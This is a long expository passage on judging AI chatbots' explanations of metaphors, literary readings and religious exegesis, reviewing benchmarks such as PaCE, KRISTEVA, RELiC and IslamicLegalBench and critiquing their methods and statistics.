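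This is a good reason to distrust high scores on such tests, but the evidence is less clear than the conclusion. Some rewritings changed the meaning, as when "muse" became "model", so the expected answer was no longer right. The collection of naturally written text had the longest sentences and the most character changes, yet Qwen scored 90.5% on it, better than on two of the collections of short, similar sentences. The models also did not have to explain any metaphor in their own words.

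Pedersen, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Explanations of Metaphors*, graded ChatGPT's and Llama's explanations of 150 Danish metaphors and idioms on a four-point scale. Both models did much better on expressions that also exist in English than on those specific to Danish, for which they presumably borrowed a meaning from English. Their explanations often lost the sentiment of the Danish expressions, so a judge should check whether an explanation conveys that an expression praises, mocks or pities, as well as what it refers to. *Beyond Understanding* (2026) found a similar weakness with Egyptian Arabic idioms. Even on idioms where all the human annotators agreed about the connotation, the best model matched them only 85.6% of the time.

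Experts disagree about what is metaphorical. Fuoli and colleagues discuss a bereaved parent who described being "forcibly thrown into this awful universe". An analyst who works word by word might mark "thrown", "universe" and perhaps "forcibly", while one who works by scenes would mark the whole description as a single metaphor. When Fuoli and colleagues compared models' coding of film reviews with their own, most of the differences were in cases like this, where analysts are known to disagree. Agreement on what a speaker implies can be far lower. In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) had people interpret 300 scenarios involving sarcasm, passive aggression and similar indirectness. Agreement was between 0.06 and 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers expected this because several readings can be valid, although some careless answers could also have contributed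 to figures this low.

### When the context supports an inference

The same explanation can be right in one setting and an unwarranted addition in another. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Born Pragmatic, Trained to Hallucinate?*, built a benchmark called PaCE around this fact. When a pacifist giving a speech says "War is war", the implied meaning is that war is cruel. When a logic professor says it to illustrate that everything is identical to itself, that meaning disappears. For an utterance *U* and an implied meaning *H*, a model *M* has to change its verdict with the context *C*:

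$$M(U,H \mid C_{\text{pragmatic}}) = \text{true}, \qquad M(U,H \mid C_{\text{literal}}) = \text{false}$$

The benchmark has more than 3,000 such pairs. A language model wrote the contexts, and three computational linguists all had to agree on each pair. They were told to reject a literal context if they saw more than a 1% chance that the implied meaning was still reasonable.

All nine models did better when the implied meaning was right (84.5% to 91.0% accuracy) than when it was wrong (70.5% to 78.9%). The gap was widest for presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Stop scratching the paint" assumes that someone is scratching it. With requests phrased as questions, such as "Can you reach the salt?", every model instead did better in the literal context, where the implied meaning was wrong.

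Li and colleagues then told GPT-4o to answer as a literal-minded logician. Its accuracy in literal contexts rose from 74.3% to 83.1%, which they take as proof that training had suppressed an ability the model already had. But its accuracy in pragmatic contexts fell from 84.7% to 57.0%, so the average of the two dropped from 79.5% to about 70%. The prompt had made GPT-4o more literal in both contexts and worse at telling them apart. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step worked better, raising its accuracy by 6.7 points in literal contexts and lowering it by 1.7 points in pragmatic ones.

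The evidence that training models to be helpful causes the problem is also weak. In the two models the researchers compared before and after this training, the gap was already 12 and 17 points beforehand and grew by little more than one point.

Other studies find the opposite error, in which models read too literally. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 25 models with 313 people on "if" sentences in four languages. People usually take "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" to mean that there is no pay without mowing. The models drew such inferences less consistently and leaned towards the literal meaning. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that extra thinking made most tested models read "some" or "or" more literally, so that "some" no longer suggested "not all". A chatbot may therefore miss an inference that the context plainly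 supports, so a judge shouldn't assume that it reads too much into a phrase.

### A procedure for figurative phrases

1. Read the phrase in its context and decide whether it is figurative there. "He kicked the bucket" may be about a farmhand and a pail of milk. If the speaker is punning, the explanation needs both meanings.
2. If the explanation calls the phrase a saying, look for a dictionary entry or for people using it independently of the question. Search for the exact words, because a fake may differ from a real proverb by only one. If nothing turns up, name the places searched.
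3. For an established saying, compare the explanation with the recorded meanings, including the attitude the saying expresses and where people use it.
4. For a fresh metaphor or an unrecorded phrase, find the feature of the vehicle that the explanation relies on, and ask whether the context lets it apply to the topic. Compare the explanation with a serious rival, and don't reject it merely for differing from a reference answer.
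5. Ask for a source for any origin story, and check that the source mentions the phrase. Strike out the story if it doesn't.
6. Check the wording. "Means" suits a recorded meaning, while "could mean" suits one that the explainer has worked out.

By these steps, the badger answer's warning about tricks is acceptable if "means" becomes "could mean", but the claim that the phrase is an idiom has to be removed.

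## Judging a literary reading against the text

Someone interpreting a novel or a poem, unlike someone explaining a one-sentence proverb, has to pick a few details out of many and argue that they matter. Critics do this by *close reading*, which means arguing from the exact wording of a passage to a claim about its meaning.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet declines to join Mr Darcy and two other guests on a walk. She tells them that they are "charmingly grouped" and that a fourth person would spoil "the picturesque". The remark sounds like a compliment, but William Gilpin, who popularised the idea of the picturesque, had advised artists to group three cows together and move any fourth to one side. A critic can therefore claim that Elizabeth is comparing the three walkers to cattle.

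The argument goes from a feature of the text (Elizabeth's words) to a context (Gilpin's advice) and then to a claim (the insult). It works because the words are in the novel, Austen could have known the advice, and Elizabeth's remark about a fourth person matches Gilpin's about a fourth cow.

### Where the chain breaks

Each link can fail. For example, a chatbot might praise the opening simile of Blake's *The Sick Rose*, although the poem contains no similes. Any interpretation that relies on that simile therefore fails.

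A reading may also rely on the wrong context. Freud was born in 1856, so Blake cannot have had his theory of repression in mind in 1794. A psychoanalytic critic may still apply the theory to the poem, but only under a frame that allows this.

The third kind of failure is a leap from correct facts to a conclusion the text doesn't support. Blake published the poem in the last year of the Terror in France, and it contains the word "crimson". A reader might conclude that the rose is France, bleeding under the guillotine. But "crimson" describes joy in the poem, and nothing else in it points to France.

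A judge can settle the first failure by looking at the text and often the second by checking a date, but people will disagree about leaps. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, therefore suggest that literary scholars give three separate verdicts on a model's reading. The scholars would first look for plain errors such as invented evidence, then judge how well the reading connects accurate evidence to its claim, and finally state how plausible they find it. Separate verdicts let a scholar reject a reading and still judge it well argued.

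Hershcovich and colleagues give the example of a story by Karen Blixen in which old Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey. The narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem", but the streets have none of the gold and jewels of the biblical city. One reader might connect the image with her failing health and approaching death. Another might find it funny, because she seems ready to inspect heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen. Both readers start from the same accurate evidence, and both could be right. The researchers have not yet tested whether scholars can distinguish the three verdicts in practice.

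A suspected allusion can be especially hard to confirm. In *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), Cameron used several language models to search Cormac McCarthy's twelve novels for echoes of the King James Bible. The system found 62 (54%) of 115 allusions critics had already documented, and another 234 for which Cameron found no earlier record.

Some of the new allusions the system found are hard to doubt. A gang in *Blood Meridian* rides into a village as "horsemen riding upon horses, all of them desirable young men", which is word for word from Ezekiel. Others have weaker support, such as the system's match between *Child of God*, where the ground swallows a man's mules, and the Book of Numbers, where the earth swallows a group of rebels. Cameron concedes that one could dismiss the match as generic imagery but defends it because both passages deal with a community's guilt. That is a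 reasonable argument for a possible allusion, but it is far too weak to justify the statement "McCarthy alludes to Numbers here".

Cameron found no case in which a model rejected a correct pair of passages. But in two cases, a model was given a McCarthy passage beside the wrong part of the Bible and still rated the connection as moderate. The models weren't accepting everything, since the first one rejected about 87% of the pairs it was given. The system found 54% of the known allusions, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the new ones are real.

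### Multiple choice

*KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,331 multiple-choice questions based on a method that the University of Texas at Austin teaches its undergraduates. Students *observe* a stylistic feature, *contextualise* the passage with outside facts, and *analyse* how the two connect. Six of the eleven question types cover features, such as what a device is called or what effect it has, three cover contexts, and two cover which feature a context helps to explain, and how.

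Sui and colleagues drew the right answers from students' exam essays in an introductory literature course. They collected 49 essays, dropped those with marks under 80%, and had GPT-4o extract the features, contexts and arguments from the rest. Another model, o1-preview, then wrote most of the wrong options, which had to resemble the right answer but be less convincing. The instructor had checked that three less reasonable options were possible for each right answer, which is a weaker safeguard than checking every option that o1-preview wrote.

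The 19 models scored between 49.7% and 69.7%, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. Three doctoral students in the humanities averaged 65.6% on a subset of the questions, and seven of the models scored higher than that. Yet Sui and colleagues report that the models trail experienced readers on 10 of the 11 question types.

Both results are correct. Sui and colleagues got 10 out of 11 by comparing the best of the three people on each question type with the best model. If we use the pooled human average instead, people beat the best model on three types, tie on one and lose on seven.

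Using the best person's score would be fairer if each person had answered many questions of every type. On the question of which stylistic feature matters most in a passage, one person scored 75% and the other two scored zero, so the comparison uses 75% as the score for "experienced readers". The pooled average is also flawed, because two of the three said they had struggled to adapt to the format. The safest conclusion is that the best models were already about as good as these three people at this kind of test.

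Some of the answers marked correct are also doubtful. When the task was to pick the most important context for a passage, the best model scored 35.7%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the pooled human average was 25.1%. The answer key may reflect only which context one student chose to emphasise.

For that question type and two others, the wrong options were the student's own answers to earlier questions, rather than options invented by o1-preview. Those three types are among the four on which the best model scored lowest. For example, the best score was 47.0% for choosing which feature a context helps to explain, but 91.0% for recognising a reasonable connection between a feature and a context, where o1-preview wrote the wrong options. Ranking real features is probably harder in itself, but some of the invented options may also have been too easy to spot.

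Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model recognises a literary device, finds it in a passage and prefers a good explanation to a worse one. They can't show whether the model would have noticed the device without help or made up a quotation to support its reading, because the model doesn't write its own answer. They also give no credit for a sound reading that isn't among the options.

The KRISTEVA scores all come from models dating from 2024 or earlier, and newer scores do not seem to have appeared. In LALA's open-ended tests of October 2026, Foster and colleagues still found weaknesses in stylistics and literary framing.

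### Finding the critic's quotation

In a harder test, the model gets no options and has to find the evidence itself. For *RELiC*, Thai, Chang and colleagues (2022) collected about 78,000 excerpts of criticism, each quoting one of 79 well-known works. They hid the quotation and left up to four sentences of the critic's prose on either side. A system then had to pick the missing passage from all the passages of the same length in the book, an average of 4,888.

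One critic writes that a single word can reveal Mrs Bennet's idea of marriage as a market. The quotation missing from the critic's passage is her remark that Jane "would have got Mr. Bingley if she could". Human readers recognised that the word was "got". The researchers' system ranked a line about a special marriage licence higher, though that line is only on the same topic and doesn't support the critic's claim.

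Matching words between the criticism and the novel ranked the right passage first 1.3% of the time, and the best system did so 9.4% of the time. Reading thousands of candidate passages was impractical for people, so six literature graduates took an easier version with three options, all from *Pride and Prejudice*. Three of them saw each question, and at least two chose correctly 93.5% of the time, while the best system scored 67.5%.

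By 2025, models could take in a whole novel at once. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) picked 292 of the cleaner examples, gave models the full text of the book, and asked them to supply the missing quotation. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.7% right. DeepSeek-R1, the best open-weight model tested, got 29.1%.

Thai and Iyyer give only slight evidence for their claim that Gemini outperformed a human expert. The expert, one of the two researchers, tried 40 examples and got 55% right (the abstract gives 50%). Gemini got 62.5% of the same 40, a difference of three quotations. Its answers were also three times as long as the real quotations on average, compared with about twice as long for the human, and a longer answer is more likely to include the right words. The models may also have remembered some quotations from training, since the novels are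 famous. Gemini was much faster, though, taking about 45 seconds per example compared with 12 minutes for the human.

In one example, both were marked wrong. In *Frankenstein*, Elizabeth speaks in court for Justine, a servant falsely accused of murder. The critic argues that the jury cannot hear this testimony, responds with a self-absorption like Victor Frankenstein's, and punishes Justine for ingratitude towards her employers. The missing quotation is about Victor, who doesn't notice the weather because his imagination is "busy in scenes of evil and despair".

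The human and Gemini both chose the passage just after Elizabeth's speech, in which the public turns on Justine and accuses her of "the blackest ingratitude". This passage is good evidence for what the critic says about the jury, and arguably for the main argument, but the critic used a different one. The scoring therefore measures agreement with one critic's choice, which is not quite the same as the ability to find evidence.

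Some wrong answers don't deserve this defence. Another critic calls Chillingworth, the wronged husband in *The Scarlet Letter*, a figure of melodrama and supports the claim with a quotation. The human found the quotation, in which "a writhing horror" twists across his face as he recognises his wife, Hester. Gemini and two OpenAI models all chose a description of his odd clothes and uneven shoulders. That passage doesn't fit, because the critic's next sentence places the quotation at the moment when he recognises Hester, and in the models' passage Hester is looking at him. The choice has some basis, since the critic also mentions his dress. A judge should test unexpected evidence against the whole claim before marking it wrong, and sometimes, as here, the test will confirm that it is wrong.

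### Which unstated facts a reader may assume

No story states everything that is true in it. Austen never mentions that Elizabeth Bennet has lungs, but a reader who assumes she does is not making anything up. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule for such cases in *Truth in fiction* (1978).

A claim is true in a story if it is true in every possible world that meets two conditions: someone there tells the story as known fact, and the world differs from ours no more than the story requires. Elizabeth has lungs because nothing in the novel requires a world where people live without them. Blake's worm flies, although real worms do not, because the poem says so.

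Lewis also gave a second version, which measures difference from the world as the story's original community believed it to be. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) describes a Sherlock Holmes case in which the two versions can give different answers. Holmes concludes that a Russell's viper climbed a rope and killed the victim, but Russell's vipers can't climb ropes. Holmes may therefore have got the case wrong under the first version, and Lewis observed that the story never quite says he was right. He could still be right under the second version if Victorian readers generally believed that such snakes could climb. "Holmes was mistaken" is therefore not a fabrication, provided the reader states which facts the argument depends on.

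Pichler and Pagel (2026), in *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models*, made tests out of this theory and two others. For Lewis, they wrote about 70 statements on each of two short German stories and labelled every statement three times. These examples are about Arthur Schnitzler's *Amerika*, whose narrator arrives in the United States and remembers Anna:

| Statement | By what the story establishes | By present-day facts | By beliefs of the time |
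|---|---|---|---|
| Anna was once the narrator's lover. | True | True | True |
| Science could determine Anna's scent precisely. | False | True | False |
| The Emperor of Austria-Hungary is Franz Joseph. | False | False | True |

The label "False" in the first column is risky because the story never mentions Franz Joseph, so it doesn't deny that he is emperor. A judge who took the label literally would accuse a reader of contradicting Schnitzler when the reader had only added a fact. The middle row shows another problem, which Pichler and Pagel credit to the philosopher Gregory Currie. Lewis's rule makes endless irrelevant facts true in a story, and listing them adds nothing to a reading.

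The best of four models, a version of Google's Gemini Flash, scored at least 0.99 out of 1 on what the stories establish, and between 0.84 and 0.92 under the other two rules. But averaged over all the models, prompts that explained Lewis's rule scored about 0.15 lower on one story and 0.17 lower on the other than a plain prompt that mentioned no theory.

The plain prompt didn't tell the models which rule to follow, so they could hardly have done so well with it unless most statements had the same label under all three rules. The test therefore mainly measures whether models can follow a short story, and only partly whether they can apply Lewis's theory.

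The second theory came from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that understanding a sentence largely means knowing what would make it true. He added that an interpreter should assume a speaker is mostly coherent. Pichler and Pagel tested this with 170 true-or-false statements about newspaper articles, and Gemini scored 0.95. News reports leave less to interpret than fiction, so this too is mostly a test of comprehension.

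The third test is the most relevant to fabrication. The German critic Wolfgang Iser used the term *gaps* for places where a text leaves out a connection and the reader has to supply it. In *Amerika*, Anna and the narrator are no longer together, but Schnitzler never explains how it ended, so the right label for "Anna left the narrator" is that the text leaves it open. Gemini's best scores on such three-way questions were 0.75 and 0.78. A chatbot has invented an event if it states as fact that Anna left, but if it suggests this as a way to understand the narrator's sadness, it has filled a gap, as Iser expected readers to do.

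(Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost zero on these questions when the prompt explained Iser's theory. Guessing would have done better, so the answers may well have been in the wrong format.)

Lewis's rule covers what happens in a story, not what the story means. A reader can use it to assume that Blake's rose has petals, but not to establish that the worm's secrecy matters, because the importance of the secrecy isn't an event in any world where the poem is told as fact.

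### Three readings of the rose

Take three claims about *The Sick Rose*:

- **Secrecy:** the worm's secrecy is part of what makes its love destructive.
- **Possession:** the worm destroys the rose because it wants to own it.
- **Broken promise:** the worm destroys the rose by breaking a promise. This is the reading with the invented line, "He swore by dawn to set thee free".

The first test is whether a reading fits every line. In the table, a reading *explains* a line if it gives a reason for the wording, *allows* a line if it merely doesn't conflict with it, and *strains* against a line if the line makes the reading less likely. The table omits the invented line.

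| Line | Secrecy | Possession | Broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| O Rose thou art sick | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| The invisible worm | Explains "invisible" | Allows | Allows |
| That flies in the night | Explains "night" | Allows | Allows |
| In the howling storm | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Has found out thy bed | Strains, since the bed was hidden too | Explains "found out" | Allows |
| Of crimson joy | Strains, since the hidden bed was joyful | Allows | Allows |
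| And his dark secret love | Explains "secret" | Strains, since an owner may want others to know | Allows |
| Does thy life destroy | Allows | Explains why love itself does the harm | Allows |

The broken-promise reading conflicts with nothing in the poem, which is a sign of weakness here because the reading also explains no line and would fit thousands of other sad poems equally well. It would have looked much better if the invented line had stayed in, because "dawn" contrasts with "night" and "set thee free" suggests that the worm holds the rose captive.

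The second test is how much each reading adds from outside the poem. The secrecy reading relies on the fairly common idea that hiding a love can harm the person loved, and Blake himself uses the word "secret". The possession reading adds the idea of ownership, since the poem never shows the worm keeping the rose from anyone else. Neither needs a fact about Blake's life. The broken-promise reading has to add the promise itself.

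Last, the judge should look for the strongest evidence against each reading. For the reading that blames secrecy, that evidence is the rose's bed, which was a place of joy even though it was presumably hidden, since the worm had to find it "out". Concealment by itself does not seem to have hurt the rose. The reading still holds because only the worm's secrecy is blamed, and only in part.

The best evidence against the possession reading is the word "secret". A possessive lover might hide from rivals, but the poem has no rivals, so this defense needs another assumption. The possession reading also remains possible, but it is weaker. Nothing in the poem contradicts the broken-promise reading, but only because the poem has nothing to do with promises.

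The secrecy reading stays at moderate under the grades proposed earlier, and the possession reading is now moderate too. Secrecy is slightly stronger because it relies on Blake's own word. The broken-promise reading can't be graded because no evidence for it remains.

The first two readings can both be true, since the worm could hide and also want to own the rose. Hershcovich and colleagues recommend grading such readings separately, as with the two readings of Madam Bæk. Someone could also combine them into one reading, in which the worm's love destroys because it is both hidden and possessive. That would explain five of the eight lines, but the objections to both readings would still apply, and the storm would remain unexplained.

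## Judging scriptural exegesis within and across traditions

A critic can read *The Sick Rose* under any frame that suits the question, but someone who interprets scripture usually inherits a frame, because religious communities have argued for centuries about which readings their texts allow. Christian scholars use *exegesis* for drawing meaning out of a text and *eisegesis* for reading meaning into it. In Jeremiah 29:11, for example, God promises "a future and a hope". Someone who takes this as a promise of promotion at work is reading the promotion into the verse. The promise comes from a letter to exiles in Babylon, and in the previous verse God tells them to expect seventy years there.

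Readers accuse one another of eisegesis, but hardly anyone admits to it. The rules for judging the accusation differ between religions and within them.

### Rules of reading

Medieval Christians commonly looked for four senses in a passage. John Cassian, a fifth-century monk, illustrated them with Jerusalem, which is literally a city, allegorically the church, morally the human soul, and anagogically (with regard to the last things) the city of God in heaven. Thomas Aquinas accepted all four senses but held in the *Summa Theologiae* that only the literal sense can support an argument about doctrine.

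Christians disagree about allegorical readings of the parable of the Good Samaritan. Augustine took the wounded traveller to be Adam, the Samaritan to be Christ and the inn to be the church. John Calvin rejected this kind of allegory in the sixteenth century because he thought it disguised the natural meaning of scripture. It is therefore accurate to attribute the reading "the inn is the church" to Augustine but not to Calvin. Showing that Luke meant it would require evidence that neither of them can supply.

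Jewish commentators distinguish *peshat*, the plain meaning of a verse in its context, from *derash*, a homiletic or legal reading that finds further meaning in the words. Rabbinic law connects the phrase "a sign upon your hand" in Exodus 13:9 with the duty to wear tefillin, small leather boxes containing passages of scripture. The twelfth-century commentator Rashbam wrote that the plain meaning is figurative, and that Israel should remember the exodus as if it were written on the hand. His contemporary Abraham ibn Ezra objected that such metaphors belong in a book of proverbs and that the Torah should be read literally here.

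Rashbam still accepted the law, so a chatbot that cited his comment as evidence that he thought tefillin were optional would misrepresent him, even though it quoted him correctly. Scholars disagree about how old the distinction is. In *Peshat and Derash* (1991), David Weiss Halivni argued that the rabbis of the Talmud used *peshat* to mean a verse's context and did not share the later preference for plain meaning.

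Muslim scholars distinguish Quran commentary based on transmitted reports (*tafsir bi-l-ma'thur*), which relies on the Quran itself, Muhammad and the earliest generations of Muslims, from commentary based on reasoned opinion (*tafsir bi-l-ra'y*). According to a saying attributed to Muhammad, a person who interprets the Quran by opinion has made a mistake even if the interpretation is correct, though scholars dispute the saying's reliability. An evaluator who applied the saying strictly would have to reject a chatbot's correct reading if nothing transmitted supported it.

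Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, argued that the ban on interpreting the Quran by personal opinion does not limit commentators to transmitted reports. He reasoned that the earliest Muslims had disagreed about many verses, so they could not all have been repeating what Muhammad told them. Even al-Tabari, the standard example of commentary by transmitted report, often weighs conflicting reports and chooses between them. The historian Walid Saleh has argued that the division between commentary by report and commentary by opinion owes more to polemic than to how commentators worked.

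In Hindu thought, even the wording of a scripture can depend on the school. The Chandogya Upanishad has the phrase *tat tvam asi*, "you are that", which Shankara took to identify the self with ultimate reality. Madhva, who held that the two are distinct, read *atat tvam asi*, "you are not that". Both readings are possible because Sanskrit merges a vowel at the end of one word with a vowel at the start of the next. A judge can normally check which words occur by looking at the text, but that does not settle the question here. *A Word-Level Digital Reader of the Prasthanatrayi with Sankara's Bhasya* (2026), a reading aid for the Upanishads and two related works, warns of "confident error" in automated analysis of Sanskrit. It presents the texts with Shankara's commentary, though Madhva would have divided some of the words differently.

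Buddhists distinguish teachings with a definitive meaning from provisional ones that need further interpretation, and their schools disagree about which are which. *FaithfulBench* (2026), a test of AI advice to religious users, therefore bases its 52 Buddhist scenarios on the Dhammapada, a collection of verses that the main branches share. The judge's guidance for each scenario covers points specific to one school. An expert was still reviewing the scenarios when the paper was submitted.

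### One question in two schools

Because the rules differ, a common fault in answers about religion is presenting one school's view as another's or as everyone's. In Sunni Islam, for example, the four main schools of law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) recognise one another as valid but often reach different rulings.

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The schools all start from Muhammad's prayer for the Negus, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died in his own country. Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, held that the law does not prescribe such a prayer for others, because this one was a special privilege of the Prophet. Al-Shafi'i held that it does, arguing that two authentic reports establish the practice and that anyone who calls it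 a privilege has to produce evidence.

Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i disagree about the burden of proof, but neither denies that the event happened. Malik sided with Abu Hanifa, and Ahmad ibn Hanbal with al-Shafi'i.

An acceptable answer has to name the school and give that school's ruling and reason. If the user has not named a school, the answer must also say that the schools differ.

| A chatbot's statement | Judgement |
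|---|---|
| "The Hanafi school does not prescribe it, because it regards the Prophet's prayer for the Negus as his privilege." | Sound |
| "The Shafi'i school prescribes it, because authentic reports establish it and nobody has shown that it was a privilege." | Sound |
| "The Hanafi school prescribes it." | A real ruling under the wrong name |
| "Islam prescribes it." | Two schools' ruling given as everyone's |
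| "Abu Hanifa thought the story of the Negus was false." | An invented reason for a real ruling |

A search can expose a misquoted verse, but it would find plenty of support for the ruling in the third row, so the judge has to check whether the named school holds that ruling. A school may not be unanimous. Ibn Taymiyya, himself a Hanbali, limited the prayer to people for whom nobody had prayed where they died, so "the usual Hanbali position" is safer wording than "all Hanbalis".

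Legal terms can also mislead. *Wajib* means "obligatory", but Hanafi jurists give it a narrower sense than *fard*, while other schools use the two words as equivalents. A chatbot that copies the term from one school's ruling into an answer about another school could misstate how binding a duty is. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring did not account for this.

### Which school a model falls back on

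If the user names no school, a model may favour one without saying so. Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models for such preferences in *IslamicMMLU*, a benchmark of 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic. On 800 of these, all four options were correct, one for each Sunni school, and the schools were not named. They reasoned that a model with no preference would choose each school's answer about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came close to this, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time.

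They also report that only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a statistically significant preference after correcting for the number of models tested. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1 giving the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. On 800 questions, that is about 285 answers, while chance would give 200, and the difference is far too large to be luck. Either the significance test used fewer questions or one of the results is wrong.

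The 25% baseline is doubtful too. One question asks whether a previously married woman can marry without a guardian. Under the Hanafi option the marriage is valid, and under the other three, which differ slightly in wording, it is invalid. A model that chose at random between "valid" and "invalid" might pick the Hanafi option half the time and so appear to favour that school.

The format also rules out the best answer, that the schools differ, because the models could reply only with a letter. The test may reveal a default, but a judge of ordinary chatbot answers should ask whether the model names the school it is following. Some models failed even when the question named one. Abdelaal and colleagues found that "madhab confusion", giving another school's ruling, was a recurring error. (*Madhab* is the Arabic word for a school of law.)

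### Exact rules and broad principles

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions from 38 legal works written over about 1,200 years. The works come from seven schools: the four above, the Zahiri school, and two Shi'i schools, the Twelver and the Zaydi. The models had to answer from memory. OpenAI's o3 then compared each answer with an expert's and marked it correct, partially correct, incorrect or a refusal.

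GPT-5 did best, with 67.65% correct and 21.25% hallucinated when its instructions included a few worked examples. Here are its results on nine of the thirteen tasks:

| Task | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a named book discusses a concept | 267 | 94% |
| Name the school a book belongs to | 49 | 92% |
| Say which other jurists an author mentions | 83 | 47% |
| List the conditions of a ruling | 34 | 47% |
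| Compare two rules | 21 | 57% |
| Summarise articles of a legal code | 57 | 58% |
| Explain the reason for a ruling | 63 | 78% |
| Apply a rule to new facts | 12 | 50% |
| Match a ruling to a legal maxim | 17 | 71% |

The headline figure is the unweighted average of the thirteen task scores, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. When every question counts equally, GPT-5's accuracy is 77% and it hallucinates on 17% of questions. The largest task inflates that accuracy because it is easy. Even Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, scored 98% on it, probably because the right answer is nearly always "yes". Without that task, GPT-5's accuracy falls to 67%.

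GPT-5 explained the reasons for rulings better than it listed their conditions, although experts consider explaining reasons harder. Elmahjub and colleagues argue that a model can explain a broad principle from general knowledge, but it cannot work out a list it has never learned, so it invents plausible items. In one example that supports this, they asked Llama 4 Maverick for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa set for a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. Abu Hanifa set six, but the model listed eight.

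The scoring probably also explains part of the gap. An answer is fully correct only if it contains every core element, and a list has more elements to miss. A model with a 90% chance of getting each of six conditions right would get all six right only 53% of the time, if the chances are independent. Some of the reasoning questions also give away much of the answer. In one, the model must explain why the sale of "one of two garments" is invalid and is told to connect the reason with *munaza'a* (dispute). The results are good evidence that models are unreliable on exact rules, but weaker evidence that they reason well about Islamic law.

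The hallucination rate also needs careful interpretation, because Elmahjub and colleagues count every incorrect answer as a hallucination. A real Shafi'i ruling given as Hanafi therefore counts the same as a ruling that no jurist ever gave. Both are fabrication in the sense used here, but attributing the first ruling to the right school would correct it, while the second has to be removed. They never count an answer marked correct as a hallucination, even if it adds a minor false detail.

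Of the benchmark's 718 questions, 51 contained false premises, including one that called *Bada'i al-Sana'i*, a Hanafi work, "the major Maliki work". Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted the false premise in four of these questions, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted it in 44. This is useful evidence about how models handle misattributions introduced by the user. Only five questions compare schools, and the sample question contrasts Abu Hanifa with his own student, Abu Yusuf.

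### When a model should decline

Atif and colleagues quote a proverb among Muslim jurists that whoever says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge. To test whether six models could admit when they didn't know, they wrote 120 questions about worship and family matters. Each question had an answer for each of the four Sunni schools in both English and Arabic, making 960 answers in total.

GPT-4o did best in English, with 46% of its answers fully correct. The figure was 56% for the Hanafi school but only 37% for the Maliki. Atif and colleagues suspect that more Hanafi material is available online. They write that Gemini 2.0 Flash did not have this disparity, but their table shows 50% for Hanafi rulings and 34% for Maliki ones.

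They then told the models to answer "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, warning that otherwise "you will go to jail". In Arabic, Gemini declined 90% of the questions and got about 1% wrong. In English, GPT-4o declined none and got about 45% wrong. Atif and colleagues conclude that declining to answer when unsure can matter as much as answering correctly. That is reasonable for religious advice, but this test is thin evidence that Gemini declines the questions it would get wrong. The test used only 48 questions in each language, so Gemini answered about five in Arabic. It declined just 20% in English, although its accuracy without the warning was only 15 percentage points higher in English than in Arabic. The warning seems to have made it decline questions in Arabic whether or not it could have answered them correctly.

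Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026), in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, built IslamicFaithQA, a larger test of free-form answers. It has 3,810 questions in Arabic and English, each with one short reference answer and no list of options to guess from. A model judge marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. But the main score is the percentage correct, so a refusal gets no more credit than a false answer, and guessing can only raise a model's score.

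The best model without a search tool, Fanar-2-27B, got about 48% right. Letting it search the Quran repeatedly and read the verses it found raised this to 57.3%. The small model Qwen3-4B, after extra training, improved from 31% to 39% with a single search and to 49% with repeated searches. In one example, the single-search version answered that the time for the dawn prayer begins at "sunrise", while the repeated-search version correctly answered "true dawn" and cited a verse.

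Bhatia and colleagues looked at 36 questions that only the repeated-search version answered correctly. The single-search version declined to answer 24 of them and got 12 wrong. They take this as evidence that repeated searching also corrects errors, which it does in those 12 cases. But they don't report how many questions only the single-search version answered correctly.

IslamicFaithQA also excludes questions on which the schools have different valid answers, since a single reference answer would be unfair. A question about the funeral prayer for the Negus would be excluded for this reason. A high score would therefore show that a model knows settled points, but a judge would still have to test how it handles disputes.

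### Christian counsel and the Book of Acts

The same problem arises in a Christian test from *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026). In one example, the user's Baptist grandmother and Catholic boyfriend disagree about whether his baptism as an infant was real. An answer fails if it presents the Baptist view as the Christian view or blurs the Baptist and Catholic views into a vague consensus. On such questions, an answer that misrepresents a named tradition can score at most 74 out of 100.

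Chao classes doctrines as primary, secondary or tertiary, and concedes that this is a Protestant scheme. It makes ordination secondary, but Catholic and Orthodox Christians consider it part of what the church is. For Catholic questions, Chao therefore marks a model down if it treats defined dogma as private opinion. This is a sensible fix, though a Catholic might still object to the scheme.

Fourteen models answered 120 scenarios and variations on them under four sets of instructions. Asking for a comparison of traditions raised the average score on secondary doctrines to 90.9, from 88.7 with no special instructions. But the three judges, which were also models, found an invented claim about a source in 54 of the 2,198 answers written under the comparison instructions. Each extra tradition needs its own evidence, so a model comparing several has more chances to make something up. Chao had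 not yet checked the judges' scores against those of human reviewers.

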